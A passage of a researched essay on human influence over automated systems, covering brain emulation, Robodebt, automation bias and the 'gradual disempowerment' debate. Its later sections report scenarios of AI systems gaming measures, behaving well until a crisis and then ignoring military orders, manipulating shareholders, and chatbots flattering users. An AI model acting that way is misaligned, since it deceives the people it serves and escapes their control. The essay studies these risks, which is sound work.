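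His conclusion depends on the uploads having to compete for a living. When he presented the essay at a NASA conference, audience members asked whether practically immortal minds would stay competitive. An upload with enough computing power of its own would not need to economise, just as a pensioner does not need to keep up with younger workers. The human part of a merged mind could then be useless for producing anything but still set the goals for the rest. In Danaher's terms, it would be obsolete by the market's standards but not by its own. This would last only while the human part controlled both the goals and the property.

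### Clark's extended mind

The British philosopher Andy Clark thinks the human part is not limited to what is inside the skull. In 1998 he and Chalmers published "The Extended Mind", which compares two people going to a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks the address up in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga, provided he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what it says.

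Clark later extended the point to everyone in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), arguing that humans have always thought partly with things outside their bodies, from speech and writing to pen-and-paper arithmetic. Butler had made much the same claim when he described machines as limbs. On this view, a person who does their best thinking with a computer has lost nothing, just as a mathematician who needs paper has lost nothing, because the tool is part of the person.

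This is a reasonable answer to who deserves credit for the thinking, but it does little to protect the lawyer's job. Otto's notebook is useful only to Otto, whereas a client can use the machine without hiring the lawyer. Buyers pay for what they cannot get more cheaply elsewhere, however closely the seller works with their equipment.

Users of an AI system also have less control over it than Otto has over his notebook, which he writes himself and nobody else edits. The company that supplies the system can alter it overnight, raise the price or withdraw it. If Clark is right that such a system can be part of its user's mind, the company would be changing or removing part of that person's mind. His theory therefore gives people more reason to worry about who owns their tools.

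### Stock's superorganism

In *Metaman* (1993), the American biophysicist Gregory Stock argued that humanity was merging with its machines, crops and livestock into a single organism that covered the planet, and he welcomed the change. He compared people to the organism's cells, trade to its bloodstream and telecommunications to its nerves. It needs neither the surgery that Bernal's linked brains required nor the ruler that directed Mumford's megamachine.

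An obvious criticism is that Stock gathered only cases that supported him. Examples of growing trade and faster communication are easy to find, but so are episodes in which the supposed organism fragmented, such as the Depression, when the value of world trade fell by about two-thirds between 1929 and 1933, or the break-up of the Soviet Union into fifteen countries in 1991. Stock's defenders could call these growing pains, but if both union and division count in his theory's favour, it has the same problem as Ellul's.

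The analogy with cells also fails in an important way, because people have purposes of their own and often pursue them at the group's expense. The cells of a body share almost all their genes, so natural selection has shaped them to work for the whole, even by dying for it. If the analogy were closer, it would be more alarming than Stock suggests, since every day a healthy human body kills tens of billions of its own cells that it no longer needs.

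### Brains mapped and simulated by 2026

Moravec's forecast of computer speeds has held up well. He estimated, from the number of calculations needed to imitate the retina, that a computer would need about 10 trillion instructions a second to do the work of a brain. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. Supercomputers reached it several years early, and a good graphics card for a home computer now exceeds it. His estimate may have been too low, since the range Restrepo used for a human brain starts a thousand times higher. But computing power is no longer the main obstacle to uploading.

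The main obstacle to brain emulation is data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same behaviour as a brain through the same internal causes. A language model trained on somebody's diary does not qualify. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but it would probably make up an answer about a childhood event that the diary left out. An emulation would recall the event or report that it could not.

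To build one, researchers have to know how the neurons connect. They slice a dead brain into very thin sections and photograph these with an electron microscope. They then use AI to trace each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct the errors. In September 2026 a team from Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it has more than 166,000 neurons, compared with about 140,000 in a 2024 map of a female fly's brain. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (2026) calls it the largest reconstruction yet by number of neurons, with about 125 million connections.

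*O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* (2026) puts the number of neurons in a human brain at about 86 billion, roughly 500,000 times the number in the fly map.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapping at the level of single connections |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, in about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | Complete, including the nerve cord |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons, mostly uncorrected |
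| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain; people have fully checked 104 neurons |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than zebrafish neurons. The images would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

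A map also leaves out much of what an emulation needs. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one fires or what the brain's many chemical signals are doing. Researchers have to measure activity in a living animal, and no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. They have recorded about half in the roundworm, and in mice they can record about a million, roughly 1% of the brain. Moravec's surgeon measures both connections and activity in a living brain, neuron by neuron, which nobody can yet do for a worm.

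Simulations have advanced despite these gaps. Models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted how its circuits respond during feeding and grooming. Computers have also run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these used greatly simplified neurons, and nobody has a map of any particular person's brain wiring to put into them.

Within days of the male fly map's release, developer Alex Wormuth had connected a simulation of it to the video game *Doom*. The program fed the screen's brightness and colour to the fly's visual neurons and converted the resulting activity into moving, turning and shooting. IlSoftware.it points out that the developers had chosen which cells would control which actions, so this was not a digital fly playing the game.

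### Brain implants by 2026

Brain implants are already in use, but they do much less than the merging Kurzweil describes. On 28 January 2024, Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, gave its first implant to Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement, and software converts the signals they pick up into cursor movements. In *The Merge*, Vance explains that Silicon Valley uses the title phrase for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one, and calls Arbaugh the closest thing we have to a cyborg.

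Neuralink had 12 users in September 2025, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk shares plan to mass-produce brain implants for paralysis, neurological disease*, and 21 by late January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Musk had announced that high-volume production would begin in 2026, but at the end of October no health authority had approved the device for general use. Far more people, over 150,000, have had electrodes implanted to treat Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, but these mostly deliver electrical pulses and do not let the user exchange information with a computer.

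Tesla Mag reports that several Neuralink users can control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, about the same as an able-bodied person with a mouse, and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. Some have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining the movements of ten fingers. A Stanford team had already reached 62 words a minute in 2023 by decoding the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease who could no longer speak intelligibly. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150. These speeds are a great improvement for somebody who can't move or can't speak, but an operation on the brain would at present give anyone who can do both roughly what a mouse and keyboard do.

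The devices have made some of their users less dependent on others. Describing his paralysis, Arbaugh told Vance, "I just draw in resources". He has since gone back to studying neuroscience. Another user has fed himself with a robotic arm. Both implants restored abilities most people have, and the users still did their own thinking.

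## Handing public and personal decisions to algorithms, from 2015

Since about 2015, governments, armies, companies and individuals have handed a growing number of decisions to software. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) defines an algocracy as a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. Markets guide people through prices, bureaucracies through rules, and algocracies through code. A single office can use all three, and an algocracy can develop without any machine seizing power.

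### Danaher's argument about legitimacy

Danaher was concerned that people would be unable to understand decisions they had to obey. This worried him more than the familiar complaint that governments gather data in secret, which he set aside.

1. A procedure for making public decisions is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
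3. So that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher thinks both results and procedure matter, because caring only about results might mean approving of mistreating witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and caring only about procedure might mean accepting a respectful process that led to disaster. On his view, an algorithm's accuracy could therefore partly make up for its being hard to understand.

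Danaher illustrates the second premise with an Amazon warehouse. Software assigns each item to any free shelf, so a novel may sit next to a saucepan. The workers know that this saves space, but they cannot find anything unless the software directs them. He thinks citizens need more than this general understanding. If a tax office selects someone for investigation, that person should be able to question the factors behind the decision. This is hard because companies and agencies keep their code secret, machine-learning systems develop rules that their programmers cannot explain, and each program depends on many others.

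Danaher doubts that people should refuse to use such systems. An understaffed tax office can catch more evaders with software, which might also be less prejudiced than its officials. So he looks for ways to live with algorithms, and finds problems with each. Human review fails if nobody understands the system, and if only a few experts understand it, review gives them power. Modestly enhanced human brains still could not follow calculations on billions of records. Citizens could record their dealings with officials, but that would give them evidence without helping them understand the systems. They could each have an AI assistant to explain the other systems, but somebody else would have to build it, and they might defer to it as well. Danaher thinks a combination of legally required review and human enhancement has the best chance, though it may not come in time.

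The first premise may be too strict. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply held by the London School of Economics, argues that obscurity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. Drivers, for instance, accept a breath test without knowing how the sensor works, and the chance to challenge the reading protects them. Two scandals under way when Danaher wrote help show which view is closer to the truth.

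### How Robodebt worked

Australia pays income support every fortnight and reduces the payment for any fortnight in which the recipient earned money. The welfare department had long compared the earnings people reported with those their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures were far apart, an officer would read the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way. In 2015 the department began replacing the officers with a scheme that became known as Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a legal blog, reproduces a royal commission's later account of the scheme.

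The software took a person's earnings from the tax records and spread them evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If they did not, or could not, the system recorded a debt, often with a 10% penalty, and the department might send debt collectors.

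Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Tax records show A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If earnings of A$1,000 would have reduced the benefit by A$400, the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. With the penalty, it issues a debt of A$5,720, although the student was paid the correct amount and owes nothing.

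Many people on benefits have irregular work, so this was bound to happen often. The scheme also treated silence as agreement. In the 2015 trials only about 40% of people had made contact, and the department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging. (Beer had designed Chile's Cybersyn to report an odd figure to the factory first too, but as a problem to look into and not as a bill.)

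Officials had several chances to stop the scheme.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
| December 2016 | Newspapers and welfare groups reported demonstrably wrong debts | Officials paused the online system to fix faults, then resumed it |
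| From 2017 | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those people's debts and kept averaging everyone else's |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government announced in November that it would stop |

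Two recipients prompted the last warning by challenging their debts in court. The department recalculated the first recipient's debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. In the second case, the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

The Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the government's Robodebt scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Families told the court of severe anxiety and, in some cases, suicide. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. The court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Ministers had expected a package of measures, mostly Robodebt, to save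 A$1.7 billion over five years, but AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit to parents in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used software called a risk classification model to score applications by the risk that they were inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model picked out cases for officials to examine. It learned from past cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials who received a high-scoring file were not told what had raised the score.

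Officials, not the software, decided whether parents owed money. They asked the parents for documents, and if a signature was missing or the parents could not prove they had paid their own share of the childcare costs, the tax office reclaimed the entire benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €100 might have to repay the full €10,000. Officials could also label parents as grossly negligent, which ruled out an affordable repayment plan. In a separate operation, an anti-fraud team stopped payments to hundreds of families because they used a childminding agency it suspected.

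Parliament had passed a strict law, but officials had chosen to read it as all-or-nothing. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading for years, then ruled in October 2019 that the law allowed smaller repayments. One of the tax office's lawyers had advised in 2017 that the office had wronged the agency's clients and should compensate them, but her superiors did nothing. The National Ombudsman had been warning about harsh fraud policy since 2010, as NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports.

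The practice ended because parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept demanding documents and explanations. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had all played a part, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The cabinet resigned a month later. DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the tax office admitted singling out about 11,000 families for scrutiny because they had dual nationality. Tens of thousands of parents had been falsely accused of fraud, and some had lost their homes or jobs. By 2025 about 70,000 had applied for compensation, and the government had accepted roughly 40,000 as victims.

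### Whether machines or ministers ruled

In the Dutch case, people clearly made the decisions. One witness told the 2023 hearings that these "were not automated decisions" and that someone had made them on purpose. The software affected which families came under suspicion, and its use of nationality made the selection discriminatory, but the all-or-nothing rule caused most of the financial damage. Officials applied that rule just as harshly to families the anti-fraud team had picked by hand.

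The Australian software did more, since it calculated debts that no official had checked. Without it, the department could not have gone from reviewing 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week. Automation also removed the officers who would previously have read the student's file and noticed that the job had ended in December. But people chose to remove those officers because the predicted savings depended on it, and decided to carry on after each warning.

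Whether ministers were in control is less clear. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the scheme's development and later became prime minister. But Morrison had signed a document saying that the law would need to change, so he had some reason to ask why the final proposal said it would not. Weber had described officials keeping power by controlling what their masters knew, and Robodebt fits that description better than it fits rule by machine.

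Robodebt also fits Danaher's account only in part. Its averaging was easy to understand, since it only involved dividing by 26. Recipients could not understand their debts because the notices did not explain the calculation, and one tribunal ruling seldom helped the next person because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. This supports Danaher's critics, since people needed lawful debts and a fair way to dispute them more than they needed to understand the software. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended both a clear way to seek review and the publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. A system that nobody could explain would be much harder to review, so Danaher's worry may apply better to machine learning than to Robodebt.

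### How well people check machines

European law has long given people a right not to face important decisions based solely on automated processing. But Dutch officials looked at each flagged file, and this protected few families. Psychologists have known for decades that people who supervise a generally reliable machine tend to stop checking it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students doing a simulated flying task with a computer aid noticed 59% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without an aid noticed 97% of them. Experience offers only partial protection. In a 2023 study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, the most experienced classified 82% correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

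Recent experiments with language models have found the same pattern. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of their three experiments, published in 2026, having the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect. Officials deciding a family's income might take more care than people solving puzzles in an online study, but quotas and hundreds of similar files might also make them less careful.

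People can adopt a machine's biases as well as its mistakes. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose between job applicants of different races. They chose each group about equally often when they had no advice or neutral advice from a simulated AI. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

Adding a reviewer can increase the number of errors. Suppose software decides 950 of 1,000 cases correctly, and a reviewer catches and corrects 10 of its 50 mistakes. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions, that adds 19 mistakes, and the total rises from 50 to 59. Review is more useful when the reviewer knows something the machine does not. The student with payslips in a drawer could have pointed out the Robodebt error at once if the department had made it easy to reach somebody who would listen.

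Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In 2025 researchers in Poland compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI aid. The share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, but the doctors were experienced and the drop came within months.

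### Maven and the Minab school strike

Danaher borrowed a distinction from the debate about military drones. With a human *in* the loop, a weapon fires only on a person's command. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself but a person can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can stop it. The experiments suggest that having a human in the loop can come close to having one on the loop if the person approves whatever the machine proposes.

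This question became urgent in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps analysts find and select targets, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

Newsweek reported in November 2026 that US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

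The strike killed the children, and Maven was in use in the campaign. Nobody has publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether a language model handled the relevant intelligence, or what the person who approved the strike had checked. If the intelligence was out of date, an analyst with paper maps could have made the same mistake. The speed of the campaign does not show whether the human decision meant anything. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but a hundred analysts working in parallel would have had almost two and a half hours for each. Investigators would need to know how long the decision took and how often analysts rejected what the system proposed.

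### Delegation inside AI companies

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

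The 26% and the 46% are not comparable, because Anthropic estimated a share of all its research work, while OpenAI estimated a success rate on the tasks its staff chose to delegate. Researchers probably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage, so 46% may overstate what the agents could do with a random sample of tasks. More than half of the delegated tasks still needed a person, which gives staff a strong reason to check the results. That reason will weaken as the success rate rises. In the flying experiment, people missed problems because the aid was usually right.

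Neither company has said how often its staff reject a research direction that a model proposes. That rate would be better evidence of who is in charge than how much of the work models do, because a director can delegate nearly all the work and still decide what the company studies.

### What people hand over to chatbots

No ministry or employer tells private users to delegate their decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts in ways that do not fit their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a building project in a forest might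 come to believe wrongly that the forest is scrubland, be pressed into ranking jobs above wildlife, or submit an AI-written comment that misstates their view.

A single conversation rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They used a Claude model to rate that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Measure | Share of conversations |
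|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In the typical bad case, users brought a suspicion, for instance that relatives were spying on them. The chatbot agreed emphatically rather than inventing a falsehood, so they came back with a bigger suspicion. Other users had the chatbot write their messages to a partner word for word. Some regretted sending them, and one summary of such cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

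These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The true rates could be higher, because users who regret following advice may never return to say so. They could also be lower. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so many moderate cases could have been rated severe. The study also doesn't compare these conversations with what people would have done otherwise, when friends, horoscopes and internet forums also pass harsh judgments on people's partners.

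In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted against their values. People seem to notice a message they regret more readily than a mistaken belief. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore reward flattery unintentionally. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

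In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The team, mostly from Google and a research firm, collected video diaries and held two-hour interviews in the users' homes and offices in 2025. Most users said AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. One woman, whom the researchers call Rhonda, relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her escape a religious cult. An American medical student said AI could not break his trust because he had never trusted it.

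This suggests that people keep using a chatbot because it makes them feel capable, even when they know it is unreliable. If so, publishing its error rates will do little to make them careful. People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains, and they also used chatbots for the most sensitive matters. But the researchers did not test whether participants' skills or circumstances had improved, and they recruited only people who already used chatbots every day, which left out anyone who had tried one and given up.

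The two studies are compatible, since the same chatbot can help a person with a job application and give them bad advice about a marriage. Neither study can show whether millions of such choices would add up to a permanent loss of human influence. But Beacock and colleagues found that participants who felt more in control of their own lives seldom felt more able to influence the labour market, the government or AI itself. One of them, a German actor, said "I can't stop it" about AI's effect on society.

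## The argument that humans could lose influence gradually, from 2019

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, described in his post *What failure looks like* how a society could hand one task after another to machines and lose control over its own direction. He began by setting aside the usual picture of an AI disaster, in which a single malicious system takes its makers by surprise.

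Machine learning works by trial and error, which suits goals that people can measure quickly. To persuade a voter called Bob to support a candidate called Alice, a program can test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because nobody could quickly measure whether the program had succeeded. Christiano therefore expected better machine learning to make persuasion far more powerful but to improve Bob's judgement much less.

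Suppose a city judges its police software by how many complaints residents make. Complaints fall when crime falls, but they also fall when the form gets longer, when the police hide their failures or when residents are afraid to complain. A system that tries enough methods will find the easiest way to reduce complaints. In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", officials would catch such tricks for a while and choose better measures. Eventually the checking would become too complicated for people, so they would automate that too, and the checking software would itself optimize some simple measure. Shareholders would still own companies on paper, but their automated advisers would manipulate them into believing they were having an effect.

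The post also describes a faster way humans could lose influence. Some AI systems might seek influence for themselves, behave well while that helps them, and then stop behaving well during a war or some other crisis. Military leaders might then issue an order and find that their automated forces ignored it.

Christiano did not think either ending was the most likely outcome. In the comments under the post, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would get AI systems to follow their intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought the slow stage might last only about a year. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that such a stage would be unstable. He argued that people whose AI systems mostly did what they wanted would immediately use them to build better ones and undo the damage, and that people who could no longer do that would go on to lose nearly everything.

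### The six claims of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Christiano's sketch depends on AI systems pursuing goals other than the ones people intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence even if each system did what its operator asked. The argument has six claims.

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems respond to what people do and broadly give them what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
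2. People keep these systems on their side partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
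5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, humans will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The second claim matters most. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate the protection they get from being needed, because nobody has ever lived without it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

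### Economies, states and cultures that no longer need people

Companies grow, ship and roast coffee for ordinary people because those people have money, and most of them earn it by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output. If machines did the work, the money would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it, and companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

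Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace workers with machines. A company can copy a program in minutes but needs years to train an engineer, and it pays payroll taxes and minimum wages only for people. Expectations can speed up the change. If students believe that machines will soon read X-rays, fewer of them will train as radiologists, and hospitals that cannot find radiologists will buy the machines. The evidence so far shows no change this drastic in jobs or pay.

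Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The paper follows the historian Charles Tilly in tracing schools, rights and votes partly to this need, since a state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had to offer them something. A government that lives on oil revenue can more easily buy the loyalty of a few powerful groups and ignore everyone else, and one that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which an automated force would do only if somebody had designed it to. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

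The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to sustain them, which limits how much they can harm those people and still survive. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have two or three. If AI systems wrote, spread and read an idea, it could survive even if its human followers died out.

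Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The personality did little harm, but it persisted partly because machines could reproduce it so easily.

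One objection is that these systems would correct one another. If automation destroyed wages, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would only shift the problem to the state, since citizens would depend on it for their living but it would no longer depend on them for revenue. One system's influence on another can also do harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway lawmakers and public opinion, and AI companies have similar reasons to resist regulation.

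History gives only partial support to the idea that people do well because they are needed. Weber pointed out that slaves had been indispensable without being powerful, so being needed helps mainly those who can withhold their work. People can also do well without being needed. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Norway remained a democracy after discovering large oil reserves in 1969.

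Neither case is conclusive, since pensioners live among relatives who work, and Norway still needs its people's labour and income tax. But both suggest that votes and laws that arose partly because states needed people can keep protecting them after that need weakens. Nobody knows how long that protection would last if the need for almost everyone disappeared at once.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

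In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now but have less and less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People get richer while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks | Machines outbid people for land, energy and materials |
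| **Culture** | Human art flourishes but has little effect on where culture goes | People cannot follow the culture around them, or it turns them against their own interests |
| **State** | Elections continue and services improve, but AI systems draft and apply most of the law | The state treats its citizens as a security risk, under laws that only machines can follow |

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the present-day situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many now produce more elaborate traditional art than before and reach wider audiences with it, but they have little influence over the states around them.

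Duvenaud told Wiblin how he thought the relative kind could turn into the absolute kind. People might live in luxury for a long time while a machine economy grew around them, and the danger would come when land or energy ran short. An economy growing at 18% a year, the rate Korinek and Suh's simulations reached, would be about a thousand times larger after 42 years. A family's acre of land might then support computers running millions of simulated minds, and Duvenaud imagined the government regarding the family's use of it as "criminally decadent".

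This requires the economy to reach physical limits and the government to stop protecting the family's title to its land. Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, counting disasters of every kind. He was more cautious about this route, saying he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not go on collecting some small rent forever.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people who hand over authority are permanently disempowered only when they have lost every realistic way to regain control. For example, a city that lets software run its buses can return to human dispatchers as long as it has people who know the job, money to pay them and a council that can give the order. On this view, whether such alternatives survive may matter more than how many tasks machines perform.

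### Whether owning the machines would be enough

Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power, bases his reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* on who would own the machines. He accepts that wages would disappear if machines did all the work, but argues that all income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AI systems invest it for them.

Davidson also considers what would happen if AI systems could earn their own wages. Anyone with a computer could copy a useful program, so competition might push its pay down to the cost of running it. If pay stayed high, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people.

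Davidson agrees that the result would be extremely unequal, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. But those few people would still hold power. For everyone to lose influence, the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would have to lose it too. Davidson doubts this would happen if their AI systems told them the truth, because they would know what was coming and be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that a loss of influence by all humans, with AI systems still doing what people want, is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue what people want.

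Davidson's post repeats Shulman's objection to Christiano. Gradual disempowerment seems to require AI that stays slightly misaligned for years, but during those years people could set millions of fast AI researchers to work on correcting the misalignment. Because the problem would be gradual, people would also have time to study it as it developed and respond.

Kulveit replied in the comments that high officials often serve the institution they supposedly control. Britain collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. If the American government's AI systems served the state as a whole, its leaders might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship.

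Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the example of the English kings. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, and the monarchs who followed gave up power with those events in mind. That looks more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment, although the example still shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it.

Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In it, customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, companies stop selling truthful ones, and leaders come to believe their own excuses for handing over control. The first step is plausible because users gave above-average ratings to some chatbot conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still much less worrying than AI that seeks power or people who use AI to seize it.

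For most people, the dispute is about who would rule them. The poorer half of American households own so little that dividends would not give them much influence, whether a few billionaires or machines held the remaining power.

### Why human owners might fall behind

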